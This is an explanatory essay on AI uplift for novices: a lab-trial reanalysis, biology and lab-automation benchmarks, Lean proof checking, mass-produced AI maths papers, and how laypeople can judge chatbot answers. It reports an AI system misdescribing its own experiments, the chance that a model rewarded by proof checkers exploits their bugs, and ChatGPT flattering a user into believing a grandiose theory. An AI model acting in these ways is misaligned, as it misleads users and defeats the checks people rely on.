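The 22nd step, the only one on which the AI group did not lead, was the last step of a core task that began with a design problem. Participants first had to choose the right components from a set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, with all the necessary information in front of them. Then they had to join the components by hand.

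Twelve of the 77 people with AI completed the task. According to the original records, 60 people requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. It therefore looked as if nearly everyone who got that far had a sound plan but most then failed in the lab, as would be expected if a lack of practical skill were the main obstacle.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a different account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many people had requested several components, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones, so the researchers recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

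| Stage reached by the AI group | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Twelve of the 77 novices succeeded, or about 16%. This is the right figure for judging how well a group of novices did on this task with the AI of mid-2025. It counts all failures together, including the 17 people who never requested materials, so it doesn't show why people failed.

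Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded at the bench. The original records had suggested 12 out of 56, or 21%. On the new count, 31 people failed with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 failed with one that could. A better model can correct bad advice even if people's bench skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made.

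The 41% is an upper estimate, because the 29 people who ended up with the right plan may have been the most careful, and careful people probably also do better in the lab. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is about twice as many, but 35 people would still have failed with a correct plan. Some of them might only have needed more time, since the trial stopped everyone after eight weeks.

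The funnel covers only the AI group and only one task. Estimating uplift from it would also require knowing how many people in the control group had a workable plan and how many of those succeeded. But the funnel does weaken the most common explanation of the trial's main result, that the models supplied the knowledge and the novices lacked the skill, because the models often failed to supply the knowledge in this task.

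### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people took the Active Site trial to confirm that tacit knowledge protects society from misuse, since a chatbot can describe a procedure but can't give anyone the practical skill to carry it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text does, which would explain why their participants preferred YouTube.

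Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. All three are scientists at SecureBio, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the trial. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, within days under supervision or within weeks alone. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures is the only skill on their list that reliably takes years.

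US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter the iGEM competition in synthetic biology each year. These figures have been cited as evidence that the basic skills are within reach. They show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of these people had teachers, so the figures are much weaker evidence of what someone could do alone with a chatbot.

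The Active Site trial provides better evidence on that point, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group taught themselves to do it within eight weeks without AI. For this skill at least, lack of training was a weaker barrier than the researchers had assumed.

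The same trial also supports the view that non-experts still face a barrier. Only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, even though the conditions were generous in some ways. They had a working, stocked laboratory, and the organisers had split the workflow into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry their own product from beginning to end. Someone on their own would have to set all this up first. Much of the relevant knowledge may also be communal, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Each member of a group knows part of the work, and no single person could write all of it down.

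Both sides accept that some laboratory skills take years to acquire, but they disagree about whether a harmful project would need them. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The argument that open access raises the risk of mass harm depends heavily on whether they are right.

On their scale, the skills that text conveys worst, such as a steady hand, are among the quickest to learn. Judgement, such as working out why an experiment failed, takes the longest to learn, but experts can put at least part of it into words. If an AI model could supply that judgement reliably, a novice might need only the few weeks of practice that the manual skills take.

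### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory could spare the user even those weeks. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The team published its work in *Nature* in 2026.

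People still did much of the work. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and the scientists did not measure what a novice could do with AutoDNA. Turner also notes that the system still depends on human expertise, even when the person requesting the experiment has none. AutoDNA shifts the need for tacit knowledge from the user to the people who build and maintain the equipment. A non-expert would need access to such a laboratory to benefit, but could then skip most of the manual training.

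A user with access to the machines also has to decide which experiment to run and what to make of the result. If the user can't judge this, the model has to, and recent tests suggest that the models of late 2026 do it unevenly. On 6 November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw laboratory data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientific papers tend to leave out.

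*AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports scores of 66.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fast progress, but the remaining mistakes are basic. In one task, Astra had to count bacterial colonies on a plate, but it missed some, counted empty spots as colonies and gave a total about 12% too high. In another, it correctly distinguished two patterns in the data but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong colony. A trained technician would have a fair chance of noticing either mistake, but a person who has never looked at such a plate would probably accept the answer.

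Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, the model is given everything the scientists knew at a certain moment and has to decide what to do next. Graders compare its answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across the five models tested, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying what something is, but 21% for those about choosing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

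These scores need some caution because the researchers work at Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, and because another competent laboratory might have made a different decision from the one in the records. For five central decisions that every model had got wrong, the researchers added one sentence to the task directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. Astra then got all five right. One hint, "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", raised its score on that task from 20% to 75%.

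Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints also illustrate the elicitation gap, because an experienced biologist might add such a sentence without thinking, while a non-expert wouldn't know anything was missing. The test probably overstates how easily even a biologist could write a hint that works, since the people who wrote the hints knew the right answers and ran each task with a hint only once.

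In AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), another recent benchmark, seven models ran 4,079 experiments in two automated laboratories. The model proposed a recipe, the machines mixed and measured it, and the model used the result to plan its next attempt. In most of these tasks it had 12 attempts. DeepTech深科技 reports that 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard for matching a target colour with four ingredients, and none of 54 did with eight. On optimisation tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment.

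The team also introduced a hidden fault in the liquid-handling equipment partway through some runs, and the models got back to the target range in 12 of 20 cases. In one run, Claude retested an old recipe and detected a change, but still mixed old measurements with new ones until the last round. In another, Kimi, a Chinese model, detected the inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Diagnosing such a fault takes the kind of judgement that Jia and colleagues place towards the slow end of their scale, and that judgement is still needed when a robot does the work.

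Automation does much better when each failed attempt costs little. In an earlier project between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein and an automated laboratory tested them. The system tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds and cut the protein's production cost by about 40%. With that many attempts, the project could succeed even if most of the recipes were bad. But a project this large needs an industrial laboratory with its own specialists, which is far beyond the budget of most chatbot subscribers.

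### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. In their November reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still treat one as future work, though they expect it could find greater uplift than the 2025 trial did. They found that newer models give better advice on the design problem and handle badly written prompts much better. This second improvement matters especially for non-experts, who don't know the technical terms that help an expert ask a precise question.

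METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some evidence that a newer model makes programmers faster. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more recent Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a piece of software used for training models. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The same figure may not apply to biology, because programmers can see within minutes whether a change works, and the participants were not novices in a laboratory.

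New models come out faster than trials can test them. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The trial's co-author at METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months, with experts as well as beginners, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Researchers in computer security have begun to compare people at different skill levels. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of how much AI helps each group, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants.

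Developers have started to test whether AI models could do the laboratory work without a human. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI commissioned a simulation of several weeks of work with harmless organisms. According to the company's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after it started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

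## How machine-generated results are checked

For some questions, checking an answer takes far less work and knowledge than finding it, so a person who could never have found the answer can sometimes verify it without trusting the system that produced it.

Factoring whole numbers is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. To write 8,633 as a product of two smaller numbers, someone can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 23 divisions leave a remainder, and the 24th, by 89, gives exactly 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8,633, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in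 an instant. Recovering them from the product by trying every prime in turn would take more than 10⁹⁶ divisions. Better methods exist, but with all the usual ones, factoring still gets harder much faster than multiplying does.

Some answers have no such shortcut. The number 8,641, for example, is prime, so there are no factors to multiply. Checking that it is prime takes the same 24 divisions as finding it out, unless the checker knows a quicker test. An answer is easy to check when it comes with something that proves it, such as a pair of factors or a counterexample to a general claim.

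### Four kinds of check

The field largely determines how cheap and how conclusive a check can be. The order in the table is rough because a huge computation can cost more than a simple experiment.

| Check | What it takes | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Usually minutes to hours of computing, once the proof is in Lean | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended theorem |
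| Computation | Seconds to weeks of computing | What the program gives for the cases it ran | All other cases, and whether the program matches reality |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to months, with equipment and skilled people | What happened in those samples | Whether it happens elsewhere, or in a patient |
| Clinical trial | Often years, with many patients | The average effect in people like the participants | The effect on one particular person, and rare harms |

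Computation ranks below proof because it covers only the cases someone runs. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that tried those forty cases would find no exception. But *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Parisi and Zamponi wanted a proof of their numerical pattern for the same reason.

When the program simulates something physical, the simulation may also be inaccurate, which is one reason GPT-5.5 could score so much better in a simulated laboratory than in a real one.

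### What Lean's kernel checks

In Lean, a statement is a kind of specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that 12 is even, for example, someone could take an existing proof that every multiple of 4 is even and give it the number 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4. If they gave it a proof about 14 instead, Lean would reject the result because the function requires a proof about 12.

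Lean's kernel, a small program, does this checking by going through the finished proof object and confirming that every part is valid. People and AI models rarely write these objects directly. They use tactics, which are programs that work out routine steps and build the object for them. The Lean Language Reference explains that bugs in tactics do not make the result unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. The kernel also checks a language model's proof in the same way however the model found it, even if it was a lucky guess.

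An author can still cheat or leave something out. Lean lets authors use a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing step and add their own axioms. One false axiom is enough to prove anything. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, and for an ordinary complete proof the list contains at most three standard axioms.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. It recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statement to be proved. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and checks that it proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

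These checks can handle very large proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November has 17 million lines. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof's 175,187 modules all compiled and that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

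### Is it the right theorem?

As Abramov found with Conway's conjecture, the kernel cannot establish that a statement means what the person asking had in mind.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for *n* of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance:

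for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of its negation. Someone who trusted the file's title would conclude that a computer had disproved one of the most famous theorems in mathematics. The proof would be valid, but the statement omits the conditions that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0.

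A statement can also be too easy to prove. Any claim about "every number greater than 5 and less than 3" is true, because there are no such numbers. That contradiction is easy to spot in a single line, but two contradictory conditions could be thousands of lines apart.

A Lean expert would spot the mistake in the Fermat example immediately, but other statements take far more reading. How much more depends largely on Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked. If Mathlib lacks a concept, someone has to define it first. Xena describes a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that requires more than 10,000 lines of new code before any proof begins. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of the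 formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. A mistake in the definitions would probably have left a group off the list or added a wrong one, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument relies on mathematicians already knowing what the answer should be, so it is much weaker when the result is new.

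The Riemann proof was an easier case, since the statement about the Riemann zeta function itself was already in Mathlib. The release also proves versions for related functions, using statements written for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes points where the functions are zero, so writing ≤ instead of < would have made the statement false.

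A formal statement can also match the official question but differ from what most people think the question is. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, explains that the system constructed a breakdown in a fluid under a smooth external force. The prize rules allow such a force, but the result leaves open the better-known question of whether a breakdown can occur without one.

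When a non-expert asks a question in ordinary language, a person or a program has to translate it into Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's tool translates the problem and then proves it, while a separate checker verifies the steps. The checker protects well against bad proofs, but it doesn't check whether the translation matches the original question.

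### What a non-expert can do with a certified file

A non-expert can learn much about a Lean file without understanding the mathematics by compiling it, listing its axioms and running comparator. An AI assistant can run these steps, as Claude Code did for Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. But users who read only the assistant's report that everything passed are again trusting an AI system, so they need to read the checking tools' output themselves.

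Checking a proof by computer also has practical obstacles. The Xena post describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly running out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent. Compiling a stranger's Lean code also means running it, and in principle it could delete the user's files, so it belongs in a sandbox.

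How much assurance a non-expert gets from a proof that passes Lean's check depends on where the statement came from. If experts have already stated a famous question in Lean, a non-expert can compare the file with their version and get nearly the same assurance as a professor. If the non-expert thought of the question, or let the model write the statement, they need someone who can read the statement. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, notes that many people who now produce Lean proofs with AI are new to the language and may not know the risks of trusting a proof because it compiles. The post recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder, so that a reader can find the few lines that need human attention.

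A certificate also cannot show that a result is new, since a correct proof may already be in print. The solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 found in 2025, for example, had already been published.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made at least partial progress on roughly 9% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

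Sending one prompt and waiting three hours takes little mathematical skill, so the release shows what non-experts might obtain when such a model becomes public. It also tests whether anyone can check answers that arrive in the hundreds.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with Lean code. In June, mathematicians had warned in the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics that a convincing proof can contain an almost invisible error, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

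The episode also shows how errors can spread when a model builds on its own work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so verifying the theorem requires checking those results as well.

Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is low, but it reflects only the errors found so far, and specialists need a long time to read hundreds of dense papers.

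Lean could spare them much of that reading. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code does not always prove the main result. Xena reports that of 290 results with code, around 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always proved the main result, and Xena's impression is that the company released the papers while some formalizations were incomplete. A non-expert who saw "comes with Lean code" beside a title could easily think a computer had checked the whole paper.

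For other papers, the check was nearly as strong as it could be. The most celebrated result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the full proof superseded in November. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues saw little room for trickery in it. Many of the remaining statements had still not been compared with the papers by mid-November, but Xena had no reason to expect these checks to fail.

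In August, OpenAI released ten results by an earlier system, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model formalized all ten. Some mathematicians objected in October that they could not examine the system behind the new proofs, and OpenAI provided summaries of its reasoning for only ten of them. This lack of access matters for understanding the results and building on them, but much less for verifying them, because the validity of a Lean proof does not depend on who or what found it.

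Until recently, formalizing papers like these would have taken too much work to be practical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have needed 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since it sets one person's working hours against elapsed time on a large computing system, but the gain is enormous either way. The search for the proof had taken 88 hours and about 10,000 agents.

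Now that models can write formal proofs quickly, the slow part is reading definitions and statements. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to formalize everything would more likely do lasting damage than good.

### Why a prediction needs an experiment

Someone has to make and test a new molecule to find out whether it will shrink a tumour. A mathematical proof can settle a question by argument alone because it starts from agreed axioms, but a prediction about a molecule starts from an incomplete description of the body. A model may have excellent data on the protein that the molecule should bind to and none on another protein that it will also encounter. Two sound arguments from the same published facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

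David Baker's group, whose work on proteins led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, used AI to propose proteins with functions that no natural protein was known to have. Bergstrom and West stress in *The AI Scientist* that the group then made the proteins to test the model's predictions.

An experiment also needs a control, because its result may have more than one explanation. Suppose a researcher adds a new compound to a dish of cancer cells and the cells die. The compound may have killed them, or the liquid it was dissolved in, or an incubator that ran too warm overnight. The control is a second dish that gets the same liquid and the same night in the incubator but no compound. If those cells live, the other explanations become much less likely.

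A treatment tried on one patient or one animal has no control for comparison. Nobody can rerun the dog Rosie's illness with her other drug but without the vaccine. Many illnesses also come and go, and people tend to try something new when they feel worst, so some would improve even after a useless treatment. A single case can be persuasive if the illness never improves by itself and nothing else changed, or if the symptoms return every time the treatment stops. A cancer treated in several ways at once meets neither condition. Clinical trials address this by randomly dividing many patients into groups and comparing the results, as uplift trials do with novices.

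Replication, in which other people repeat the experiment, protects against luck and local mistakes. It becomes more important when a machine can propose thousands of candidates. Suppose an AI model suggests 1,000 compounds, of which 10 work. A laboratory test detects 80% of those that work but also gives a false positive for 5% of those that don't. The test will pick out 8 good compounds and about 50 useless ones, so only about 14% of the positive results are correct. If a second laboratory independently repeats the test on all the positives, about 6 good compounds and 2 or 3 useless ones will remain, so about 72% of the compounds that pass both tests work. This calculation assumes that the laboratories make unrelated mistakes, and the second test would add very little if, for example, both had bought the same mislabelled cells.

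*Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026) describes a *Nature Communications* paper in which predictions far outnumbered experiments. The researchers trained a model on 22 million enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, to predict an enzyme's function from its sequence. They tested it on data they had held back from training, which is standard practice, and then applied it to 450 enzymes whose functions were unknown. They checked three of those predictions in the laboratory.

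The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of the 450 for more than a decade and had already ruled out the paper's predicted function for it by experiment. She then went through the other predictions and found hundreds of errors. The model had predicted the same very specific function for twelve enzymes. It had also predicted that an enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli* makes a substance that *E. coli* does not make. Of the supposedly new results, 135 were already in UniProt, a public database of proteins.

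Some of these errors could be confirmed without a decade of experience. Anyone could have looked up the 135 enzymes in UniProt and checked the *E. coli* mistake against a textbook. But someone had to suspect a problem first, and Thomas thinks nobody would have caught it if a person with de Crécy-Lagard's expertise hadn't happened to read the paper. De Crécy-Lagard needed a team of colleagues to get the correction published, and it was rejected several times first.

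The model had also passed its developers' test on data held back from training. Such data usually come from the same source as the training data, with the same gaps and mislabelled entries, so a model can reproduce the source's mistakes and still score well. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because an enzyme's behaviour in a test tube does not depend on what a database records.

### Can AI check AI?

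If there are too few specialists to read all the results, another AI model could read them. How much this helps depends on whether that model makes the same mistakes as the one that produced the results.

Suppose a model's answers contain a serious error 10% of the time, and a second model that reviews them misses one error in five. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any kind of error, 2% of all answers will be wrong and still pass. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a misconception the two models share, which the reviewer never catches. Those errors affect 5% of all answers. The reviewer also misses a fifth of the other errors, which adds 1%, so 6% of all answers are wrong and still pass. Adding ten more reviewers of the same kind would almost eliminate the 1% but not reduce the 5%, and a person reading the verdicts would see eleven approvals for each of those wrong answers.

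Models can share errors because they learn from much the same texts and databases. Kamayani Gupta, who interviewed Thomas, pointed out that wrong predictions, once published, become training data for later models. A model that had learned from the enzyme paper might well confirm that paper's mistakes. The risk is greatest when one system reviews itself. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI presented in 2024, was meant to handle everything from the idea to the peer review for about $15 a paper. Bergstrom and West write that it misreported the methods of its own experiments in ways that are hard to catch without knowledge of the field. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a better model can miss its own errors when it reviews its own work.

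Human review is also fallible. Bergstrom and West found a 2024 paper on surgery in infants in which a sentence breaks off into a chatbot's apology for not having access to patient data. The authors, reviewers and editors had all let it through.

A checker is more likely to make different mistakes from the system it checks if the two work in completely different ways. Lean's kernel is a good check on a language model because it follows fixed rules and is not trained on text. The kernel can also have bugs, so people have written other checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative for the current version of Lean, and by November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities could run several checkers on the Riemann proof.

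This arrangement failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers. The file had no gaps, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days after the file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument that exploited the bug to a short proof of "False", a statement that should never be provable. The developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

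An independent kernel called nanoda did not have the same bug. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that Kumar also showed how one proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two programs with different bugs will rarely fail together on a proof written in good faith, but a proof can be designed to get past both. An AI model rewarded whenever the checkers accept its output might find such a combination without anyone intending it, which is a good reason to treat its proofs as the manual recommends.

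Some projects already rely on AI judgement for the parts that no kernel can check. Lean Pool, a library listed on the Lean package index Reservoir, uses fixed automatic checks and language models instead of the demanding human review used by Mathlib, so that it can grow faster. It contains 129 projects and about 900,000 lines. The kernel still checks Lean Pool's proofs, but the definitions and statements have less protection because a reviewing language model may make the same mistake about a definition as the model that wrote it.

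An AI review is easier to verify when it reports an error. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin discovered another bug in Lean's kernel that July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers did not have to trust the model, because they could inspect the bug themselves. Finding a sign error on page 40 may take days, but confirming one that a model has pointed out may take a specialist minutes. Even a non-expert could confirm that a "new" enzyme already has an entry in UniProt. If the reviewing model reports no errors, the person asking has no specific finding to check and can rely only on the judgment of a second AI system.

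## Why a non-expert may not recognise a wrong answer

Most people have never examined the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, yet they are right to believe it. They trust scientists whose work they could not check. A non-expert who gets an answer from a chatbot also has to decide whether to trust a source that seems to know more than they do, but many of the usual signs of a trustworthy expert don't work for chatbots.

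### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asks how it can be rational to trust an expert. Patients who believe a diagnosis usually have evidence about the doctor, such as years of training or a colleague's recommendation, but none for the diagnosis itself. In Hardwig's account, they have good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons to believe the diagnosis.

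Hardwig thinks a layperson can often do no better than trust experts. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Laypeople can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether the objections are any good. Experts also depend on each other in this way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known where a given number in it came from.

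The desk study of novices and biology questions supports Hardwig up to a point, since the people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a chatbot repeats a textbook, the chain ends with the scientists behind the textbook, but if it announces a discovery, the chain ends with the model, and the user has to trust that the model produced real evidence. The chain can also lead back to the user, when a chatbot returns the user's own guess in more technical language.

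### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig described laypeople's trust in experts as blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice can often find some reason to trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people, and each kind of evidence is less helpful to a non-expert judging an AI system that answers questions.

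Novices usually can't judge whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but they can notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater can learn to give them. In people, fluent technical language is still some evidence of knowledge, since it is hard to learn one without the other. This doesn't hold for language models, which can write a false proof as quickly and fluently as a correct one.

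Agreement among sources supports a claim only to the extent that the sources reached it independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that even a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's opinion. Getting the same answer from a chatbot five times may likewise give little more evidence than getting it once.

A benchmark score is the closest thing an answer system has to a credential. A degree is useful evidence because a person who can pass an advanced examination can almost always do the basics too. An AI model that passes one may still fail at basic tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did when it miscounted the colonies on a plate. The score also measures the model working alone, and a non-expert may get much less out of the model because of the elicitation gap.

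Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Chatbots earn no fees, but developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that affirm their views. The resulting bias towards whatever the person asking already believes is harder to correct for than a drug company's bias, which favours the same drug whoever reads the report.

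Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Answer systems can build up a similar record, because anyone can see whether a program they wrote runs or a repair they suggested works. But most users have tested their chatbot on emails and recipes, which is little evidence of how well it does mathematics. The company may also change the model, and the old record is then for a different system.

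Some philosophers doubt that this search for evidence is worthwhile. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but argues against trying to solve Goldman's problem. Someone with a chatbot's answer could follow that advice by suspending judgement, but not if they have to decide whether to take a medicine.

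### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how he then began to speculate that numbers might change over time. After 36 messages, the chatbot was telling him that he had "pierced the veil". The idea became a theory called chronoarithmics. ChatGPT soon claimed that the theory had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

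Brooks repeatedly tried to check what ChatGPT told him. Futurism reports that he asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times, and he looked for most of the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. When he asked whether they were stuck in a role-playing loop, ChatGPT gave a several-paragraph argument. Four old friends were enthusiastic, but they had only seen screenshots of the chatbot's replies, so their agreement added almost no evidence. He had used ChatGPT for years at work and at home, where it had a good record. Shortly before the conversation began, OpenAI had released an update that let it remember details from earlier chats.

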